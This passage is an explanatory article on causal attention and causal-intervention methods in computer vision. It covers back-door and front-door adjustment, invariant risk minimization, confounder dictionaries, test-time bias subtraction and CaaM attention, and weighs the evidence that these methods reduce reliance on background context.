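# Causal attention and causal intervention in computer vision, and whether they reduce spurious correlations

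## Spurious correlations, confounders and what an intervention is

Causal attention and causal intervention are approaches in computer vision that aim to stop image-recognition networks from relying on an object's context, such as the background, lighting and co-occurring objects. A network can often predict "cow" from a green field, because most photographs of cows show one. Since about 2020, many researchers have used tools from causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with cause and effect, to weaken this link between context and label.

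A spurious correlation is a statistical link between a feature and a label that holds in the training data but fails when conditions change. *The Clever Hans Mirage*, a survey by Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), gives background, texture and secondary objects as typical examples. The word "spurious" can mislead, because the correlation may be real and not an accident of sampling. Cows do stand on grass more often than camels do, but that correlation may not hold in a different country or season, or with a different camera.

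### How a classifier comes to rely on context

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization, or ERM. Given n training images x with labels y, it looks for the network parameters θ that make the average loss ℓ, a measure of error, as small as possible:

$$\hat\theta_{\mathrm{ERM}}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)$$

That average does not separate features of the animal from features of the field. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a network trained on cows in pastures and camels in deserts. The network can reach a low training error by labeling green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels, but it then fails on a cow on a beach. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows the same failure in a commercial image tagger, which labeled a cow on an alpine pasture "cow"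 with 0.99 confidence. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included water, beach and seashore, but not cow.

A calculation from Arjovsky and colleagues' paper shows why minimizing error favors spurious cues. Let a cause X₁ produce an outcome Y with some noise, and let Y produce a by-product X₂ with noise of variance 1. If X₁ and the noise in Y both have variance 10, the least-squares prediction of Y puts a weight of about 0.09 on the cause and 0.91 on the by-product, because the by-product tracks Y more closely as long as nothing disturbs it. At variance 20, the weights are about 0.05 and 0.95. Only the regression on X₁ alone keeps the same coefficient in both settings.

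In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) measured how much networks rely on an image's background. They cut objects out of photographs from ImageNet, the standard collection for training image classifiers, and pasted them onto other backgrounds. Networks trained on ImageNet lost 6 to 14 percentage points of accuracy when the new background came from a random class instead of the object's own class. Both conditions involve cutting and pasting, so the difference isolates the effect of the background. Networks trained only on backgrounds, with the objects removed, classified about 40–50% of the original images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing.

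Newer networks still rely on backgrounds. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) placed objects on backgrounds at increasing semantic distance from them. The accuracy of all 35 models they tested fell steadily, by about 9 to 19 points from the closest backgrounds to the most distant. When they put objects on plain black, white or noise backgrounds, accuracy also dropped, by some 12 to 16 points compared with the original photographs. Part of that loss may come from the editing, but context evidently can help recognition as well as harm it, so a method that discarded context entirely would probably lose some accuracy.

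### Attention in image networks

Many of these methods intervene on a network's attention. A convolutional network passes small filters over the image and produces a grid of feature vectors. An attention module added to such a network computes a weight for each position in the grid, or for each feature channel, and multiplies the features by that weight. Regions with high weights have more influence on the final label.

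A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each one as a vector, called a token. In every layer, each token takes in a weighted average of all the tokens. The model computes the weights by comparing the token's "query" vector q with every token's "key" vector. The weights are softmax(qᵀK/√d), where the columns of K are the key vectors and d is the dimension of the query and key vectors. The softmax function makes the weights positive and makes them sum to one. Attention also combines information from the patches in an extra class token, which the classifier's last layer uses to predict the class.

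In both designs, ERM learns the attention weights along with the model's other parameters, so grass receives weight whenever it lowers the training loss. Causal attention is an attention module whose training is meant to favor features that cause the label and suppress features that belong to the context. There is some evidence that how a model combines information from different patches matters. In one vision transformer, Bersch and colleagues found images in which many patches indicated the right object but the final prediction was wrong. However, most of the fall in accuracy came from images in which few patches indicated the object, so a better weighting would have few useful patches to emphasize.

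### Causal models and the do-operator

Saying which features "cause" a label requires a model of causes. A structural causal model has a graph, whose arrows run from causes to effects, and an equation for each variable. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues write this equation in *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) as xᵢ = fᵢ(εᵢ; paᵢ), where paᵢ stands for the direct causes of xᵢ (its "parents" in the graph) and εᵢ for everything the model leaves out.

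An intervention replaces one of these equations with a fixed value. The do-operator, written do(X = x), means that somebody sets X to x from outside, rather than observing that X equals x. In the graph, setting X deletes every arrow into X and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. Kaddour and colleagues illustrate the difference with an espresso machine. The reading on a working barometer is good evidence of the pressure in the boiler, so observing it changes the probability of a given pressure. Breaking the barometer and forcing its needle to zero leaves that probability unchanged, because it doesn't affect the pressure.

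A confounder is a variable that influences both the supposed cause and effect, making them correlated even when neither causes the other. Suppose a doctor gives an expensive treatment to very ill patients and a cheaper one to healthier patients. Even if the treatments work equally well, patients who get the expensive one will have worse outcomes, because their initial health affects both which treatment they receive and how well they recover.

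Causal methods in vision apply the same idea to photographs. *Causal reasoning in typical computer vision tasks* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) identifies the simplest causal graph in the field, in which X is the image, Y the label and C the context. Arrows run from C to both X and Y, and from X to Y. The paper's example is a classifier that learns sheep from pictures containing grassland and fails on a sheep in the snow. Context may not cause the label, since being in a meadow does not make an animal a sheep, but the methods assume that it does and try to remove its influence.

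### Back-door adjustment

X and Y are associated through two paths in that graph. One is the arrow from X to Y. The other goes backwards along the arrow into X and reaches Y through the context. Pearl's *Causal inference in statistics* gives the back-door criterion, which tests whether a set of measured variables Z blocks every path of the second kind. If Z does, the effect of setting X can be computed from observational data by averaging over Z, a theorem stated in Javidian and Valtorta's *An Overview of The Back-Door and Front-Door Criteria*. Here is the usual observational probability, followed by the adjusted one.

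$$P(Y\mid X)=\sum_{z}P(Y\mid X,z)\,P(z\mid X)$$

$$P(Y\mid do(X))=\sum_{z}P(Y\mid X,z)\,P(z)$$

In *Visual Commonsense R-CNN*, an early application to vision, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020) compare the observational and adjustment formulas and point out that they share the first factor and differ only in the weights. The observational formula weights each context by how often it accompanies X, while the adjustment formula weights it by how often it occurs overall.

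Suppose 60% of the images in a collection have a grass background and the rest have sand. Among the images that contain a cow-like shape, 90% have grass and 10% have sand. The shape is a cow with probability 0.9 on grass but only 0.5 on sand, perhaps because camels can have a similar outline.

| Context | P(cow), given shape and context | Weight in observation | Weight in adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
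| Grass | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Sand | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Weighted average | | 0.86 | 0.74 |

Observation gives 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86, and adjustment gives 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. The adjusted figure is the expected share of cows if the shape appeared on grass and sand in their overall proportions.

Adjustment therefore does not make the prediction ignore context. The values 0.9 and 0.5 stay in the formula, and the answer depends on how common grass is in the collection. If grass made up 20% of the images instead of 60%, the adjusted probability would be 0.58. Subtracting one formula from the other shows when adjustment matters at all:

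$$P(Y\mid X)-P(Y\mid do(X))=\sum_{z}P(Y\mid X,z)\,\bigl[P(z\mid X)-P(z)\bigr]$$

The difference disappears if the object appears in each context as often as other things do, or if the label probability is the same in every context. The procedure would not help a classifier that already classified the shape the same way on grass and sand. If the training proportions still hold, the best guess for a photograph in which the sand is plainly visible is 0.5, not 0.74.

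Adjustment can also raise a probability. Wang and colleagues found that in MS-COCO, a large set of everyday photographs with labeled objects, the adjusted probability of seeing a person given a toilet is higher than the observed probability. Toilets mostly appear with sinks and other restroom items, in pictures that rarely include people. Adjustment gives less weight to those items and more to chairs, handbags and other objects that often appear with people.

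The formula needs an estimate of P(Y | X, z) for every context z with nonzero weight. If the cow-like shape never appeared on sand in the training set, the data could not supply the 0.5 in the table, and a network would have to extrapolate. Positivity requires every class to occur in every context. A photograph collection can easily violate it, for example by having no picture of a cow in a kitchen. Hernán and Robins (2020), in *Causal Inference*, include positivity and exchangeability among the conditions for identifying a causal effect, and *Positivity* (2022) adds a third, consistency. Exchangeability means, roughly, that no confounding remains once the context is fixed. Consistency means that setting X to a value has the same result as that value would have had if it arose by itself.

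### Front-door adjustment

Back-door adjustment also presupposes that someone has measured the confounder. Front-door adjustment avoids that by using an intermediate variable M that carries the effect of X to Y. In vision M is usually the set of features that a network extracts from the image. The formula is

$$P(Y\mid do(X))=\sum_{m}P(m\mid X)\sum_{x'}P(Y\mid m,x')\,P(x')$$

where x′ runs over all values that X can take, and not only the one in the image at hand. It combines two simpler effects. The effect of X on M is just P(m | X), because the confounder has no arrow into M and nothing else links the two from behind. The effect of M on Y does need correcting, since X influences M and shares a confounder with Y. The inner sum corrects it by averaging over X, which amounts to a back-door adjustment with X itself in the confounder's place.

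Front-door adjustment is attractive for vision because it doesn't require anyone to list the contexts. It does require that the whole effect of X on Y pass through M, and that the confounder affect M only through X. It also requires positivity, meaning that each m must occur together with each x′.

### Invariance across environments

A different route leaves the contexts unnamed and compares subsets of the data instead. An environment, or split, is a subset of the training data in which the context has a different distribution from other subsets. In one country 80% of the cow photographs might show pasture, and in another 90%. The link between cow and pasture varies from one environment to the next, while the link between cow and animal shape should not. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), the method that Arjovsky and colleagues proposed, looks for features on which one and the same classifier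 is optimal in every environment. Their practical version of the objective is

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e}\Bigl[R^{e}(\Phi)+\lambda\,\bigl\lVert\nabla_{w\mid w=1}\,R^{e}(w\cdot\Phi)\bigr\rVert^{2}\Bigr]$$

Here Φ is the whole network, Rᵉ is its average loss in environment e, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term is the ERM objective. In the second, w is a dummy multiplier on the network's output, fixed at 1. If scaling the output up or down slightly would reduce the loss in some environment, the gradient there is not zero and the penalty grows. A network that relies on pasture incurs this penalty because the right degree of confidence in "green, therefore cow" is not the same at 80% as at 90%.

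Invariant risk minimization (IRM) requires a label for the environment each image came from, but not a list of contexts. According to *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), its guarantee for unseen environments covers linear models trained on sufficiently diverse environments. Deep image networks are not linear, so the guarantee does not cover them.

### Test sets and kinds of shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is later used on. Out-of-distribution tests evaluate a model under such a shift, and most of the evidence on causal methods comes from a handful of these tests.

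- NICO, from He, Shen and Cui (2019), in *Towards Non-I.I.D. Image Classification*, has nearly 25,000 photographs of 19 animal and vehicle classes, with 9 or 10 labeled contexts per class, such as a dog on grass or in a car.
- NICO++, from Zhang, He and colleagues (2022), in *NICO++*, enlarges the idea to 232,400 photographs of 80 classes, with 10 contexts common to all classes and 10 more specific to each.
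- ImageNet-9 is the set of nine broad classes with exchanged backgrounds that Xiao and colleagues built.
- ImageNet-A, from Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, consists of 7,500 unaltered photographs in 200 ImageNet classes, all of which a standard network, ResNet-50, got wrong.
- ObjectNet, from Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, in *ObjectNet*, holds 50,000 photographs, for testing only, of household objects with random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints.
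- Waterbirds, from Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, pastes waterbirds and landbirds onto water and land backgrounds, with most birds on the matching one.

Some of these sets measure reliance on context better than others. ImageNet-9 changes little except the background. ImageNet-A covers many kinds of error, including confusion over color and texture, so a better score there doesn't necessarily mean less reliance on context. ObjectNet varies rotation and viewpoint as well as background, and accuracy on the 113 classes it shares with ImageNet falls by 40–45%. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) attributes part of that fall to cluttered scenes. It estimates that isolating the object would raise accuracy by around 30% at best and still leave a gap of at least 15%.

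For Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues divide the images into four groups, one for each combination of class and context, and report worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the group where the model does worst. An ordinary ERM network reached 97.3% accuracy on average but 60.0% on its worst group. The average hides this failure because exceptions are so rare. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land, so positivity holds in this data set, but only narrowly.

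Waterbirds tests a network on familiar contexts in new proportions, while other tests use contexts absent from training. He et al. call the first problem proportional bias and the second compositional bias. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of shifts from real applications, similarly distinguishes subpopulation shift, where the test domains all occur in training but in different proportions, from domain generalization, where none of the test domains do. *Change is Hard* (2023), however, counts attributes entirely missing from training as one of four types of subpopulation shift.

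When only the proportions of contexts change, the training data can in principle supply P(Y | X, z) for every context, and adjustment only has to weight them. But a context that never appeared in training has no term in the adjustment sum. Familiar groups can also shift in ways that their labels don't capture. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of bird species within the minority group of Waterbirds while keeping the same four groups, and most of the existing methods it tested lost a notable amount of worst-group accuracy.

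A classifier can make more errors in new contexts even when the classes stay the same. Beery and colleagues trained one on pictures from wildlife cameras fixed at ten locations in the American Southwest. It misclassified 19.06% of new pictures from those locations and 41.04% of pictures from nine other locations, although the overall mix of species was similar. Cropping the pictures to the animal, which removes most of the background, lowered the error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the rate at the new locations was still more than double.

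## The case for adjusting predictions over a list of contexts

Back-door adjustment averages predictions over contexts, but photographs rarely come with their contexts labeled. Since 2020, several research groups have argued that a network can approximate this average from ordinary training data. They give the network a confounder dictionary, a fixed or learned list of vectors that stand in for the possible contexts, and combine each prediction with the whole list. If this works, it would reduce spurious correlations without anyone having to label backgrounds, take new photographs or divide the data into environments. The extra layers also need little computation.

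### Learning from neighboring objects

Much of this work follows the pattern of Visual Commonsense R-CNN, which Wang and colleagues built to learn features for image regions that other systems could use to write captions or answer questions about pictures. They wanted an equivalent for objects of language models such as word2vec, which learn to represent a word by predicting the words around it. But they worried that predicting neighbors would only teach a network what tends to appear together. If most keyboards and mice sit on tables, a network may connect both with the table and miss that they belong to the same computer.

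One method takes the feature vectors of objects in other images, adds them as context for a pair of objects, and tests whether one object in the pair still predicts the other. The images themselves don't change.

The network trains on MS-COCO images in which people have drawn a box around each object. It computes a vector of 1,024 features for every box. Let x be the vector of one object and y that of a neighbor. One branch predicts the object's class from x, and another predicts the neighbor's class using the adjustment. The training loss is the error on the object plus the average error over its neighbors.

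The dictionary has 80 entries, one for each MS-COCO class. Entry zᵢ is the average feature vector of all objects in class i. An ordinary detector supplies these vectors before training, and they stay fixed during it. Wang and colleagues accept that many confounders, such as color or the type of scene, are not objects. They treat objects as signs of those confounders, so a toaster and a refrigerator may indicate a kitchen.

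An attention step then sets how much each entry counts for the neighbor in question:

$$a_i=\mathrm{softmax}_i\!\left(\frac{(W_3y)^{\top}(W_4z_i)}{\sqrt{512}}\right),\qquad \mathbb{E}_z[g_y(z)]=\sum_{i=1}^{80}a_i\,P(z_i)\,z_i$$

Here W₃ and W₄ are learned matrices that map both vectors to 512 dimensions, and P(zᵢ) is the frequency of class i in the data. For a sink and a dining table, the toaster entry received an attention weight of 0.75 and the refrigerator 0.11. The weights make less sense when the two objects are barely related, as with a dog and a vase, where the model attended to the giraffe entry.

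The score for each possible class of the neighbor adds a contribution from the object to one from the context:

$$f_y(x,z)=W_1x+W_2\,g_y(z)$$

Averaging over the wrong variable can create a spurious correlation instead of removing one. Suppose talent and beauty are unrelated, but both help actors become famous. Among famous actors, the two will then be negatively correlated, since an actor who lacks one probably has the other. Fame is a collider, a variable that two others both influence. To keep colliders out of the adjustment, Wang and colleagues used a separate network, trained on synthetic data, that estimates whether one variable causes another. They discarded the few training samples with the strongest signs of a collider. This raised the captioning score only from 131.5 to 131.6 and did not change accuracy on questions.

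### Moving the average inside the softmax

Taken literally, the back-door formula requires a separate prediction for every context, followed by an average:

$$P(y\mid do(x))=\sum_z P(z)\,\frac{e^{f_y(x,z)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x,z)}}$$

Here the subscripts y and j run over the possible classes. Doing this for every pair of objects is expensive, so Wang and colleagues use an approximation called the normalized weighted geometric mean (NWGM). It replaces the ordinary weighted average of the probabilities with a geometric one, which raises each probability to the power P(z) and multiplies the results. Geometric means of probabilities generally don't sum to one across the classes, so the method divides by their total. The softmax denominators are the same for every class and cancel out:

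$$\mathrm{NWGM}_y=\frac{\prod_z e^{P(z)f_y(x,z)}}{\sum_j\prod_z e^{P(z)f_j(x,z)}}=\frac{e^{\sum_z P(z)f_y(x,z)}}{\sum_j e^{\sum_z P(z)f_j(x,z)}}=\mathrm{softmax}_y\bigl(\mathbb{E}_z[f(x,z)]\bigr)$$

The average now sits inside the softmax. Because the score is a sum of linear terms, it can move further in without any additional error:

$$\mathbb{E}_z[f(x,z)]=W_1x+W_2\,\mathbb{E}_z[g_y(z)]$$

The network therefore needs only one pass with an averaged context vector, instead of one pass per context. The only approximate step is replacing the ordinary mean with a geometric one, but the resulting error can be large. Suppose a classifier decides between "cow" and "not cow" in two equally likely contexts, and its logit (the score for "cow" minus the score for "not cow") is 4 on grass and −2 on sand. The probabilities of a cow are then 0.98 and 0.12, which average 0.55. The approximation averages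 the logits instead, which gives a logit of 1, or a probability of 0.73.

With logits of 1.2 and 0.8, both calculations would give 0.73. The approximation is accurate when the contexts lead to similar predictions, which is when adjustment is least needed. When context changes the prediction a lot, as in the cow example, the error can be as large as the correction the method is supposed to make.

### Gains on captions and questions

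Wang and colleagues added their features to existing captioning and question-answering models and compared them with two sets of control features. One set came from the same network trained only to classify objects, and the other from the same network trained to predict neighbors as well, but without the adjustment. These are the results with Up-Down, a standard model. The caption score, CIDEr-D, measures agreement with human-written captions.

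| Features | Caption score | Correct answers (%) | Captions naming an absent object (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector features | 122.3 | 63.2 | 12.8 |
| Plus features from classifying objects | 125.9 | 64.5 | 12.0 |
| Plus features from predicting neighbors, no adjustment | 127.5 | 64.7 | 11.2 |
| Plus features from predicting neighbors, with adjustment | 130.5 | 65.4 | 10.3 |

The adjusted features did best on every measure, and also with stronger downstream models and on a test of commonsense reasoning about movie scenes. But most of the improvement over the original features came from the additional training. The adjustment accounts for 3.0 of the 8.2 points gained on captions and 0.7 of the 2.2 gained on questions. With MCAN, a stronger question-answering model, it added only 0.3 points. The new features also could not replace the original ones, because on their own they scored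 115.2 on captions, compared with 122.3 for the originals.

A further experiment weighted the classes only by their frequencies P(z), without attention, which is closer to the back-door formula. The caption score fell from 131.6 to 128.9, and question-answering accuracy fell from 67.7% to 67.2%. The unadjusted control had reached 128.6 and 67.4% with the same kind of downstream models, so this more literal adjustment had almost no benefit.

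The reason is that the score is additive. If the weights are the same for every image, the averaged context vector is too, and W₂ turns it into a constant that the network adds to each class's score. An ordinary classifier can already learn such a constant. The gains therefore seem to depend on attention weights that vary from image to image, which the formula does not include. Replacing the dictionary's class averages with random vectors lowered the results to 127.5 and 66.9%, so its contents did matter. However, a later attempt to replicate dictionary-based pretraining failed, as discussed below.

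### Pre-trained knowledge as the confounder

Context can more easily mislead a network that has few examples to learn from. In few-shot learning, a network trains on a large set of classes and then has to recognize new ones from perhaps one or five labeled images each. Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2020) argue in *Interventional Few-Shot Learning* that the pre-trained knowledge is itself a confounder, because it determines which features the network extracts from an image and also brings in associations that affect the label. In their example, most of the dog pictures show yellow grass, so the classifier mistakes a lion on yellow grass for a dog.

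As evidence, they report that a stronger pre-trained network was more accurate on average, but less accurate on test images that looked unlike the labeled examples. They suggest that a stronger network recognizes grass and color more reliably, so these features from pre-training outweigh the little it has learned about lions and dogs. They argue that with many examples, neither yellow nor green grass dominates the lion pictures, and ordinary training comes close to an intervention. If so, the adjustment should partly make up for having few examples.

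Their version of the back-door formula sums over pieces of pre-trained knowledge d:

$$P(Y\mid do(X=x))=\sum_d P\bigl(Y\mid x,\,d,\,g(x,d)\bigr)\,P(d)$$

The function g(x, d) describes the image in terms of one such piece. Yue and colleagues propose three ways to implement the formula, all with equal weights P(d).

- **Feature-wise adjustment** divides the features into equal blocks, for example eight blocks of 64 for a network with 512 features. It makes a prediction from the active features in each block and averages the predictions.
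- **Class-wise adjustment** treats each pre-training class as a piece of knowledge. It multiplies the class's average feature vector by the probability that the image belongs to that class, averages these products over all classes, and appends the result to x. This step uses the NWGM.
- **Combined adjustment** applies the class-wise version and then splits the longer vector into blocks.

On miniImageNet, a standard few-shot test with five classes per task, a linear classifier with one example per class reached 56.26% accuracy without adjustment. Feature-wise adjustment raised this to 57.37%, class-wise to 59.45% and combined to 60.13%, with 95% confidence intervals of about ±0.5 points. With five examples per class, combined adjustment raised accuracy from 76.38% to 77.97%. It improved every method that Yue and colleagues tried, on two data sets and with two networks. When the new classes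 were bird species from a different data set, it raised accuracy with one example per class from 42.25% to 45.14%.

Across the simple classifiers, the average gain was 3.58 points with one example per class and 1.15 with five. Yue and colleagues expected this because, on their account, confounding is worst when examples are scarce. The pattern fits their causal explanation but doesn't rule out others, since extra features and averaging over several predictions can also stabilize a classifier that has little data. A more direct test measured how much the network's strongest activations fell inside the box around the object. This rose only from 25.22% to 26.67% with one example per class, and from 29.02% to 29.85% with five. If the adjustment had worked mainly by turning the network away from the background, the change would probably have been larger.

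Researchers also disagree about whether it is possible to adjust for pre-training. *Concept-wise Fine-tuning Matters in Preventing Negative Transfer* (2023) likewise treats the pre-training data as a confounder, but rejects back-door adjustment because such data sets are often too large to access and divide into strata. Yue and colleagues avoid this problem by using the network's own features and classes as the strata. The sum is then easy to compute, but it isn't clear that a block of 64 features, or a class such as "ashcan", represents a context in the way that grass or sand does.

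### Subtracting a bias at test time

Some methods estimate the confounder's effect and subtract it from the prediction instead of averaging over the confounder. *Long-Tailed Classification by Keeping the Good and Removing the Bad* (Tang, Huang and Zhang, 2020) applies this idea to data sets in which a few common classes have most of the images and many rare classes have only a handful each. On such data, ordinary networks tend to assign rare objects to common classes.

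Tang and colleagues treat momentum, a standard part of the training algorithm, as the confounder. At each step t, the algorithm updates the network with a running total of gradients, vₜ = μvₜ₋₁ + gₜ, where gₜ is the current gradient and μ is typically 0.9. Since most images belong to common classes, the total mostly reflects those classes and pulls the features of every image toward a common-class direction. Tang and colleagues estimate this direction, d̂, from a moving average of the features during training.

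Momentum can take infinitely many values, so no list could contain them all. They argue that a classifier with normalized features and weights approximates the adjustment during training. At test time, they compute the score that the classifier would give if only the pull toward common classes remained, and subtract it from the actual score. They compare the subtracted term to a placebo, which shows how much of a patient's recovery is not due to the drug. For class i, the final score is

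$$\mathrm{TDE}_i=\frac{\tau}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\frac{(w_i^k)^{\top}x^k}{(\lVert w_i^k\rVert+\gamma)\lVert x^k\rVert}-\alpha\,\frac{\cos(x^k,\hat d^k)\,(w_i^k)^{\top}\hat d^k}{\lVert w_i^k\rVert+\gamma}\right)$$

TDE stands for total direct effect. The vector x holds the image's features, and wᵢ holds the classifier's weights for class i. Both are divided into K groups, and τ and γ are constants. The amount subtracted is largest when both x and wᵢ lie close to the common-class direction, and α sets the strength of the subtraction.

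ImageNet-LT is a version of ImageNet with 5 to 1,280 training images per class and a balanced test set. The table gives accuracy in percent, grouped by the number of training images per class. The last row shows the best earlier method in the comparison, which trains the features on the unbalanced data and then rebalances the classifier.

| Method | Over 100 images | 20–100 images | Under 20 images | All classes |
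|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 66.1 | 38.4 | 8.9 | 45.0 |
| Normalized classifier | 67.9 | 42.7 | 14.7 | 48.6 |
| Normalized classifier with subtraction | 62.7 | 48.8 | 31.6 | 51.8 |
| Rebalanced classifier | 60.2 | 47.2 | 30.3 | 49.9 |

Subtraction more than doubled accuracy on the rarest classes, from 14.7% to 31.6%, but lowered it by about five points on the most common ones. In object detection and segmentation on LVIS, a data set with more than 1,200 classes, the full method raised average precision from 22.6 to 28.4, and from 2.5 to 22.1 for rare classes. For these tasks, subtraction had to exclude the "background" class. When applied to that class too, it reduced average precision from 25.7 to 23.4, because a bias toward background is useful when most candidate regions contain no object.

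This is good evidence that subtraction works for rare classes, but weaker evidence for the causal account. The rebalanced classifier comes within two points without relying on any theory about momentum. The derivation implies α = 1, but Tang and colleagues used 3 for ImageNet-LT, after tuning on validation data, and 1.5 for LVIS. In practice, α lets the user trade accuracy on common classes for accuracy on rare ones. The experiments used only convolutional networks, and a later section covers subtraction in transformers.

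### How newer methods use the dictionary

Researchers still use confounder dictionaries in 2026, mostly with learned entries instead of class averages. Some versions are used for segmentation, which a later section covers. Three others, for medical diagnosis, image retrieval and driving, differ considerably from the original formula.

**Skin lesions.** A network that diagnoses skin lesions from close-up photographs may learn to rely on imaging artifacts. *Unsupervised Causal Prototypical Networks for De-biased Interpretable Dermoscopy Diagnosis* (Jia, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses two encoders, one for signs of disease and one for everything spurious. To keep the two sets of features separate, training penalizes their mutual information, a measure of how much one set reveals about the other. The spurious branch learns 50 prototypes, or typical feature vectors. To make a diagnosis, the network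 combines the disease features with each prototype and averages the resulting probabilities. Jia and colleagues call this step an NWGM, but their formula averages the softmax outputs directly. The method therefore avoids the error in the cow example and is closer to real back-door adjustment than Visual Commonsense R-CNN is.

On HAM10000, a set of about 10,000 images in seven classes, the new model reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) of 80.5%, compared with 73.5% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 76.4% for the best competing method. Removing the averaging step lowered the new model's score to 77.0%, and removing the mutual-information penalty lowered it to 75.2%. On PAD-UFES-20, a smaller set of smartphone photographs, removing the averaging lowered balanced accuracy from 70.0% to 66.0%. These gains from averaging are among the largest that the adjustment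 itself produces in any of these methods. But the experiments used each data set's standard splits, so they don't show how the model would perform on images from a different clinic or camera. They also had no artifact labels to confirm what the 50 prototypes represent.

An image retrieval system maps images to vectors, called embeddings, and looks for the nearest match. A bird photographed in a wetland may bring up other wetland birds of the wrong species. *CouCE* (Yuan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) keeps a dictionary of 2,048 vectors, filled with the parts of recent embeddings that vary a lot within a class but little between classes. The method assumes that these parts describe the background. For each image, it estimates the background component using attention over the dictionary, and a penalty pushes the embedding to be at right angles to that estimate. Separately, it randomly alters the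 strength of different spatial frequencies in the feature maps, to imitate changes in lighting and appearance, and penalizes the network if its similarity scores change.

In a test on bird species that were absent from training, the baseline found a correct nearest match for 71.14% of images. The dictionary alone raised this to 72.32%, and the full method to 73.23%. For car models, the figures were 90.06%, 91.47% and 92.73%. The gains are modest but appeared with all three loss functions that Yuan and colleagues tried. Strictly speaking, the dictionary does not perform back-door adjustment. Yuan and colleagues write that their attention weights approximate the probability of each background given the image, but the back-door formula requires each background's overall probability. The network then suppresses the estimated background instead of averaging over backgrounds.

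An autonomous car could learn to brake at every intersection because the vehicles around it usually brake there. *CausalVAD* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adds a dictionary to VAD-tiny, a network that plans a car's path from camera images. To build the dictionary, the paper runs a trained copy of VAD-tiny over the training set and clusters its features into 10 typical vectors for objects, 3 for map elements and 6 for the behavior of other road users. The new network uses attention over these vectors to estimate the effect of context, then subtracts that estimate from its classification scores and from the features it passes to the planning stage.

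Tang and colleagues describe this as an approximation of back-door adjustment, not a proof that the model has identified a causal effect. Their derivation assumes that context adds a term to the network's features. Under that assumption, the back-door formula keeps the average of the context term in the prediction. The network also subtracts that average, so its output does not match the formula.

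On nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives, the average distance between the planned path and the one the human driver took fell from 0.74 to 0.54 meters, and the collision rate fell from 0.44% to 0.11%. On turns, which are rarer in the data than driving straight ahead, the distance fell from 1.07 to 0.69 meters. ORION, another system in the comparison, had a smaller average distance, 0.34 meters, but a higher collision rate, 0.37%.

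Tang and colleagues also fed the networks false speeds to test how much they relied on the car's own motion instead of the scene. With the speed set to zero, the error rose from 0.74 to 6.94 meters for VAD-tiny and from 0.54 to 4.80 meters for the new network. Both errors grew about ninefold, so this test barely distinguishes the two networks' reliance on speed. The difference was clearer with a false speed of 100 meters per second, when the error was 18.31 meters for VAD-tiny and 6.01 meters for the new network.

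The most demanding test was Bench2Drive, a simulator in which the car's decisions affect what happens next. Without training in the simulator, the new network completed 19.42% of the routes successfully, compared with 14.18% for VAD-tiny. Its advantage over VAD-tiny carried over to an unfamiliar environment, but DriveMoE, a system designed for this kind of driving, reached 48.64%.

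## The case for separating cause from context inside attention

A confounder dictionary adds an estimate of context to features the network has already extracted. Other methods intervene earlier, in the attention layers that weight those features. These layers learn from image labels alone, which don't show where the object is. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Attention for Unbiased Visual Recognition*, conclude that attention is confounded too, and that a network has to learn which features cause the label and which only accompany it.

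Wang and colleagues have only weak evidence that ordinary attention does harm. Adding CBAM, a standard attention module, to a ResNet18 network lowered accuracy from 42.61% to 42.46% on NICO, the photographs of animals in labeled contexts, but raised it from 33.67% to 34.31% on ImageNet-A. Ordinary attention does not solve the problem either, and they proposed a causal attention module, CaaM, to replace it.

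### Two complementary attention maps

CBAM computes a score z for every position and channel in a grid of features x. CaaM uses the score to divide the features into a part c, meant to hold causes, and a part s, meant to hold context:

$$c=\sigma(z)\odot x,\qquad s=\sigma(-z)\odot x$$

The sigmoid function σ turns a score into a number between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Since σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), c and s add up to x. For example, a feature with a score of 2 contributes 88% of its value to c and 12% to s. Reversing the sign of z would swap c and s, so any difference in what they hold has to come from the training losses.

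CaaM can replace several consecutive blocks of a network. Between blocks, it merges c and s, then divides the result again, so a later c can still contain information that an earlier block assigned to context. The final prediction uses only the last c.

The transformer version computes c with the usual attention weights, softmax(qᵀK/√d), and s with softmax(−qᵀK/√d). Each set of weights sums to one, so the two sets are not exact complements. If a query's scores for three patches are 2, 0 and 0, the weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11 for c, and 0.06, 0.47 and 0.47 for s. The context part therefore gives the most weight to the patches that match the query least, which may not be the context that misleads the classifier.

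### Why coarse splits can remove useful features

To make c and s different, CaaM trains c to predict the label in the same way in every split of the training data, much as IRM does. Wang and colleagues treat this as a form of back-door adjustment, in which each split stands for one value of the confounder. Ideally, every context would have its own split, but this would violate positivity because some classes never occur in some contexts, as with fish in the sky. The usual solution is to merge contexts into larger splits that contain every class.

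Merging can cause over-adjustment, which means adjusting for something that carries part of the effect of interest. In Wang and colleagues' example, one split combines sky and grass, and all the birds in the sky have their wings spread. That split differs from the others in wing position as well as background, so training discourages the network from using either.

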